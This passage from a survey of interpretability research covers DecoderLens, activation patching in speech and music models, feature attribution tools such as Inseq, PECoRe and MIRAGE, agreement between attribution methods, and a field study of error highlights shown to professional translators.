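| 21–24 | the correct sentence |

Most of the sentence was available to the decoder by layer 15, and the later layers corrected one phrase. Good transcriptions generally appeared at earlier layers than good translations of the same recordings.

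The other tasks showed broadly similar gradual refinement. A small model was trained to find truth values that make a logical formula true. By its third layer it could solve formulas joined only by "and", where each variable can be set separately. At that layer it still failed on "either not d or not a, but not both", setting both variables to false because both had a "not" in front. One layer later it had the right answer. In translation between English and French, Italian or Dutch, quality rose quickly about halfway up the encoder, but translation into Xhosa and Zulu showed no such jump.

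The exception was a test that asked for the capital cities of 193 countries. All three sizes of the language model Flan-T5 did better using a middle layer than the top layer when the country's name was capitalized, but the top layer was best when the name was lowercase.

The decoder learned to work only with the last layer, so an earlier layer may hold the same information in a form the decoder can't use. An empty output therefore does not prove that the information is missing. Langedijk and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method cannot show which part of a layer solves a task, or how.

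Fluent output can also be misleading, because the decoder evidently fills gaps with text it tends to produce. Glazer and colleagues used essentially the same method, under the name Encoder Lens. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 of Whisper-large-v3 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". With another model, Qwen2-Audio, the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the outputs for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues think the model had memorised it from its training data.

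The gradual improvement isn't universal either. In both speech recognisers tested in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), readable text appeared only at the last block of the encoder. In one of them, swapping in representations itself added errors, even at the last layer. DecoderLens is therefore most useful for forming hypotheses. It gives the decoder input that it never receives in normal use, so it can't establish that the model reaches its answer through the intermediate answers. It may still have a practical use. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) tries stopping Whisper's encoder early to transcribe languages with little training data, such as Javanese.

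### Restoring a sound altered by its neighbour

People often say "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because their lips are already closing for the *p*, which linguists call place assimilation. Listeners still hear "clean". In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) asked whether and how wav2vec2 also recovers the intended word. They took a version fine-tuned to transcribe English and tested it on sentences from two earlier experiments with people. They used the original recordings from one experiment and made new recordings for the other.

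The model restored the original consonant more often when the next sound explained the change, as in "cleam pan" for "clean pan", than when it didn't, as in "cleam spoon". It still restored the consonant in about 40% of the unexplained cases, perhaps because forms like "cleam" are not words. When the altered form was a real word, as with "rum" for "run", the model mostly kept it. A preceding sentence that made "run" more likely helped human listeners but made no difference to the model.

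To find where the change happens, Pouw and colleagues trained decoding probes to tell *n* from *m* at each of the 12 transformer layers. When the model went on to write "clean", the probes classified the sound as *m* in the early and middle layers and as *n* in the last ones. When it wrote "cleam", they classified the sound as *m* throughout.

The probes showed where the change happened but not what caused it, so the researchers took two recordings, "thim packet" and "thim leaflet", which the model had transcribed as "thin packet" and "thim leaflet". They ran the model on "thim leaflet" again, each time replacing one component's output with its output for "thim packet". If the transcript changed from "thim" to "thin", that component carried information that affected which word the model wrote.

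Replacing the output of feed-forward networks in layers 1 to 5 had this effect at the first sound of the second word, the *l* or *p*. Replacing it for the whole word worked no better, so the consonant alone was apparently enough. From layer 6 on, replacements worked only at "thim" itself, which suggests that the information had already moved there. Two attention heads, in layers 4 and 5, seem to have moved it. The cue therefore reached "thim" several layers before the probes detected an *n*.

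This is the strongest causal evidence in any of these studies, because the swap produced a specific, predicted letter rather than just a worse transcript. Its main weakness is that it rests on few examples. The pattern for the feed-forward networks held in several other pairs, but different attention heads mattered in different pairs. The researchers also changed only one component at a time, so they could not tell how components work together.

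### Instruments and genres in generated music

In *Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models*, Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues (2024) applied DecoderLens and this kind of swap to MusicGen, a Meta model that composes music from a written description. They asked it for four-second pieces with one of four instruments or in one of six genres, and used a separate sound classifier to judge the results.

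The researchers applied DecoderLens to MusicGen by sending each layer's output directly to the component that normally turns the final output into sound. In the smallest model, instruments became easier to recognise in the last few of its 24 layers. Scores for most genres hardly changed across layers, but electronic dance music scored high from the start. The model may tend towards dance music by default, since its training data contain a lot of it. But much of the sound from intermediate layers was distorted, and a classifier may mistake distorted sound for dance music. This second explanation is at least as likely, because the last layer's representations differed greatly from all the others.

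For the swaps, the researchers averaged a component's output over 100 descriptions specifying, say, a piano, then substituted this average while the model was generating guitar music. Swaps in the feed-forward networks worked best, particularly in the last layer, and instruments were easier to change than genres. In all three model sizes, however, the swaps removed the guitar much more effectively than they introduced the piano, and they also altered other aspects of the music. Because almost any disturbance can make a guitar harder to recognise, removing it is fairly weak evidence that a component represents "guitar"; producing a clear piano would have been strong evidence.

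Some later work on music searches for a model's concepts without a list drawn up in advance. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) takes this approach and cites the MusicGen study as an example of research limited to concepts that people already have names for. Researchers have made less progress in tracing how components work together to produce a musical feature, which *Music Circuit* (November 2026) still describes as largely unexplored.

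## Are explanations of a model's output reliable, and do they help users?

### Scoring the words of a sentence

Someone using a translation system is more likely to ask why it wrote a particular word than what each layer does. Feature attribution is meant to answer that question by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to a given output.

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, give an example from M2M-100, a translation model with 418 million parameters. It translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as *De leraar verliest zijn baan*, which makes the teacher a man and the job "his". The model writes one word at a time, so its input for *zijn* (his) included the Dutch words it had already written. These were the scores for *zijn*:

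| English input | Score | Dutch so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.03 | De | 0.06 |
| teacher | 0.03 | leraar | 0.13 |
| loses | 0.07 | verliest | 0.18 |
| her | 0.21 | | |
| job | 0.10 | | |

The method behind these scores, input × gradient, multiplies the numbers that represent a word by the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when those numbers change slightly. "Her" scored highest, even though the model's pronoun had the wrong gender. "Teacher" hardly counted, but the masculine noun *leraar* did, so the model may have matched the pronoun to the noun it had already generated. The researchers then tried the gender-neutral noun *leerkracht* with the correct pronoun, *haar*. The noun's score for the pronoun was 0.18 higher than with *leraar*, and the pronoun's probability was 0.20 higher.

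An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it matches what people consider a good reason. Most people would expect "her" to determine the pronoun, so an explanation that gave "her" all the weight would be plausible. If the model had relied on *leraar* instead, that explanation would be unfaithful and would hide the cause of the error.

Inseq is an open-source toolkit for calculating such scores. Explaining how a model sorts a text into a category takes one score per input word, but explaining generated text takes a new set of scores for every word the model produces. With Inseq, users can calculate these in about three lines of code for most text-generating models in Hugging Face's software library. Users can choose methods based on gradients, on internal values such as attention weights, or on perturbation, which means changing part of the input and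 measuring the effect on the output.

Sarti and colleagues also used it to study gender bias. They had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences meaning "he/she is a …", each with a different occupation. The Turkish pronoun *o* has no gender, but the model translated it as "she" only five times. With two of the three attribution methods, the word for the occupation tended to get a higher attribution score when the job had a more uneven split between men and women in US labour statistics. The correlations were weak, at 0.22 and 0.25.

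Inseq is still maintained, though releases are irregular. Version 0.7.0, which added interactive visualisations, came out on 2 February 2026, almost two years after the previous version, according to Gitpedia. piwheels' *inseq* page lists a small update on 6 March. In late February, the software directory ecosyste.ms listed six code contributors and 438 stars, which programmers use roughly as bookmarks. Inseq therefore looks like a research tool with a modest following, and it depends on a few people.

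### Which words depend on the context?

Analysing a translated page can easily produce tens of thousands of attribution scores, most of them of no interest. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduced PECoRe, a method for narrowing them down. It looks for words in the translation that depend on preceding sentences, then for the words in those sentences that they depend on.

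Take "Are they at the hotel?", which in French is *Sont-elles à l'hôtel ?* if "they" are all women and *Sont-ils à l'hôtel ?* otherwise. Only an earlier sentence can settle it. PECoRe first lets the model translate with the context. It then removes the context, makes the model go through the same translation again, and compares the probabilities of all possible next words at each position. The measure that worked best overall was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

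D = Σ P(w with context) × log [P(w with context) / P(w without context)]

The sum runs over every word w the model could write next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context raises the probability of *elles* from 0.1 to 0.8 and lowers that of *ils* from 0.9 to 0.2. Then D is 0.8 × log 8 + 0.2 × log (0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If the probability of *hôtel* changes from 0.94 to 0.95, D is about 0.001. PECoRe keeps the words whose D is well above the average for their sentence.

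The second step traces each of these words to its cue. PECoRe takes the word the model would have written at that point without the context, here *ils*, and computes the difference between the probabilities of *elles* and *ils*. It then uses gradients to score each context word by its influence on that difference. The first step provides stronger evidence than the second, because removing the context directly tests whether it matters, while the gradients only estimate which part of it matters.

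Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on 650 English-to-French translations in which people had marked the ambiguous words and their cues. PECoRe's results agreed reasonably well with the annotations on average, but agreement varied a lot between sentences. Agreement was also lower when the second step started from the words PECoRe had found instead of the ones people had marked.

The test showed that a model can choose the right pronoun for the wrong reason. On film dialogue, the larger of the two OpusMT models chose the correct pronoun 83% of the time, but it needed the context to do so in only 58% of cases. In the rest, it would have been right without the context, often because it defaults to the masculine.

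PECoRe was probably most informative on ordinary text without annotations. In one case that nobody would have thought to put in a test set, a model translated a rugby score of "26-00" as "26:00", as if it were a time. PECoRe traced the mistake to "10:00" in the previous sentence, and the model did not make it without that context. Another model used the feminine *elles* for a king and a princess because of a "mob of market women" in the previous sentence.

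### Linking answers to their sources

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before answering and add what they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A reader who wants to check the answer needs to know which document it came from. The simplest solution is to ask the model for citations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* with two 7-billion-parameter models, and Zephyr left 55% of its sentences without a citation and Llama 2 left 62%. Even a correct citation doesn't establish that the document influenced the answer, since the model may have relied on what it learned in training.

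Their alternative, MIRAGE, applies PECoRe's two steps with the retrieved documents as the context. It finds the words in the answer whose probabilities change when the documents are missing, traces them to words in the documents, and cites the documents those words come from. Other attribution methods, including Value Zeroing, could replace the gradients in the second step.

Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgements on 1,144 short answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. It agreed with people 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after they tuned it on 142 annotated examples. TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters that judges whether one text follows from another, agreed with them 68.0% of the time on the original texts and 84.2% once Google Translate had put everything into English. MIRAGE did about as well without a second model or a translator.

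These figures measure plausibility more than faithfulness. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, but they could not know whether the model had used it. A faithful method's results should sometimes differ from their judgements, for example when a document supports an answer the model produced from memory.

The next test used longer answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It had no human judgements, so it used TRUE to evaluate the citations. Precision is roughly the share of citations that help support their sentence, recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, and F1 combines the two.

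| Model | Source of citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | the model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 | the model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE was clearly better for Zephyr. For Llama 2, it found more of the support but also added many wrong citations. The judge, TRUE, made mistakes too. In one answer, Zephyr wrote that entering a code prevents false alarms, but according to the document, the code stops an alarm that has already gone off. TRUE accepted the document as support, while MIRAGE cited nothing.

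Both models date from 2023, and some developers have since trained models specifically to cite their sources, so the comparison with self-citation is out of date. The argument about faithfulness still applies, because a model trained to produce good citations can still cite a document it did not use. But MIRAGE needs access to the model's internals and takes a lot of computation with large models and long documents.

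### Do attribution methods agree?

PECoRe and MIRAGE both need an attribution method for their second step, and the choice of method can change the result. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) compared six common methods on DistilBERT, a small text model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used each method to pick the words that mattered most to the model's answer.

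To measure the agreement between two methods, they scored each word 1 if both methods had picked it and 0.5 if only one had, then averaged the scores, leaving out words that neither had picked. If each method picks four words and they share two, the agreement is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 6, or 0.67. If they share none, it is 0.5. A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), found an average agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for random picks.

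Some of the disagreement arises because researchers often highlight a fixed number of words, which can leave out a word that scored almost as high as the last one shown. Kamp and colleagues proposed keeping a word only if it scores higher than both its neighbours and higher than the sentence average. This brought the two most deviant methods, Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input, closer to the others. But it also increased the number of words these two methods highlighted from four to about seven, which makes overlap more likely.

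The methods also tend to select different kinds of words. In article-noun phrases such as "the ships", one gradient method almost always selected the noun, while Gradient × Input selected the article nearly half the time. The methods often select the same part of a sentence but different words within it. When Kamp and colleagues counted phrases instead of single words, agreement rose to 0.69, against 0.57 for random picks.

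Even so, Integrated Gradient and Gradient × Input often agreed with other methods no better than with randomly shuffled copies of their own scores. Ignoring negative scores brought all six methods above that baseline. Gradient × Input produced the 0.13 for *leraar* in the Dutch example, so that score is better treated as a hint than as a measurement, and swapping the noun was the better test.

Agreement is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Two methods that work in similar ways can make the same mistake.

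### The same method on nearly identical speech models

For speech, even a single method can give inconsistent results. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned wav2vec2 nine times for each task, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The tasks were recognising a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and working out the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task. The researchers assumed that the nine versions relied on much the same parts of a recording, so a reliable method should give those parts similar scores for every version.

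For every pair of versions, they took the highest-scoring 20% of each recording and measured the overlap, which would be about 20% by chance. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent of the four methods, but its overlap did not exceed 50% for most tasks. The overlap for LIME, a perturbation method, was usually barely above chance with 10-millisecond pieces. Averaging the scores within each word afterwards did not help.

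Attribution did work when the researchers perturbed whole words and the task was to understand a command. Consistency was much higher for all three parts of the command, though somewhat lower for the location than for the other two. In a command like "turn on the lights", silencing "lights" removes the clue to the object, which leaves little room for the scores to differ. But a speaker's voice is present throughout the recording, and no combination of method and input was consistently reliable for recognising gender or identity.

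Some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences between versions of the model. If a recording offers many equally good clues to the speaker's gender, two versions could learn to use different ones, and a faithful method would then give different scores. High consistency wouldn't prove that a method is faithful either, since a method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly consistent but useless.

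### A trial with professional translators

In *InDeep × NMT* (2022), Sarti and Bisazza planned field studies to test whether InDeep's tools made professional translators' work faster and more enjoyable. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues carried out a large field study with 42 professionals, half translating from English into Italian and half into Dutch. It tested highlights that mark probable errors in a machine translation. Marking errors is not the same as explaining the translation, but one type of highlight was based on the model's own internal uncertainty.

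The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by NLLB, an open model with 3.3 billion parameters. In each language, three translators first corrected the texts on their own. Another twelve then corrected them in the main experiment, in four groups of three:

- One group saw no highlights.
- One saw "oracle" highlights, on the passages that at least two of the first three translators had changed.
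- One saw "supervised" highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked.
- One saw "unsupervised" highlights. For these, the researchers ran NLLB ten times with random parts switched off and marked the words whose probability varied most.

The remaining six translators in each language assessed the quality of a sample of the results.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster, and individual differences affected speed more than the type of highlight did. With highlights, two thirds of the translators were up to twice as slow on biomedical texts as in a later task without them, but the same proportion were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

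The highlights also led Italian translators to edit more and Dutch translators to edit less. Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch translators changed 14% without and 9% to 11% with them. In Italian, translators changed 37% of the text marked by oracle highlights, while those who couldn't see the highlights changed 18% of the same text. So the highlights prompted some edits that translators would not have made otherwise.

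The table gives the average number of errors left in the sample, with major errors in brackets.

| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected machine translation | 150 (55) | 134 (39) |
| Corrected without highlights | 98 (19) | 101 (24) |
| Corrected with oracle highlights | 44 (6) | 120 (32) |
| Corrected with supervised highlights | 99 (28) | 134 (30) |
| Corrected with unsupervised highlights | 119 (42) | 84 (18) |

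Translators with oracle highlights had by far the best result in Italian, but in Dutch they did worse than those with no highlights. Unsupervised highlights showed the opposite pattern. With three translators per group, one careless or very thorough person can shift these figures a lot, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the types of highlight.

Highlights most clearly helped translators correct serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 of these, such as a missing "not" or two swapped numbers. Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights and 60% to 63% with highlights.

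### Accurate but not useful

Better detection may not be enough to get translators to correct more errors. The unsupervised highlights marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, while the supervised ones marked only 62%, but translators corrected 60% in both cases.

A highlight shows where a problem might be, but not what it is or how to fix it. Highlights also miss errors and mark correct text, so a careful translator still has to read everything and check the highlights as well. One translator called them "more of an eye distraction", and some ended up ignoring them. Only one of the six who worked with oracle highlights said they made editing faster and easier. Most translators believed the highlights had not influenced their editing, but the editing logs suggest otherwise, so their opinions alone are not a good measure of usefulness. Sarti and colleagues propose combining highlights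 with suggested corrections, which would at least explain why a passage is marked.

Sarti's dissertation of December 2025, which won the European Association for Machine Translation's Best Thesis Award for 2025, is about this gap between research and use. In a summary, *From Insights to Impact*, Sarti (2026) writes that findings about the inside of language models rarely bring practical benefits to end users, and proposes developing and evaluating methods end to end. Outside InDeep, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue similarly in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its work by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions beyond interpretability research. The extra corrections of planted errors would count as a modest success by that standard, but PECoRe and MIRAGE still need a comparable trial with users.

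Another obstacle is the size of explanations, which Zuidema discussed that month in a masterclass talk that InDeep lists as "Too Much Information". A complete explanation can be faithful but too long to follow, and speech is an extreme case. Wav2vec2 takes in 16,000 numbers per second of sound, and a gradient method scores every one. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and Kamp's work on highlighting shows that even the number of words displayed can change how much two explanations seem to agree.

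### Applications in the partners' fields

Global Textware, one of InDeep's partner companies, recruited the professionals for QE4PE together with the translation company Translated. According to Kamp's personal website, Kamp spent three months at the research organisation TNO from February 2025 to continue working on explanations of language models.

Two other partners, the music service Chordify and FloodTags, work on subjects that match projects in InDeep's *Publications* list. FretboardFlow, a 2025 system by Vélez Vásquez, Burgoyne and two co-authors, works out where on a guitar's fretboard to play the notes of a chord, which is close to Chordify's business. A 2025 study by Lejeune and Hendrickx on translating news reports of floods, with a focus on locations, would suit FloodTags. The list doesn't mention either company in connection with this work, so their involvement is plausible but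 unconfirmed. Both projects also seem to be more about building useful tools than explaining what a model does.
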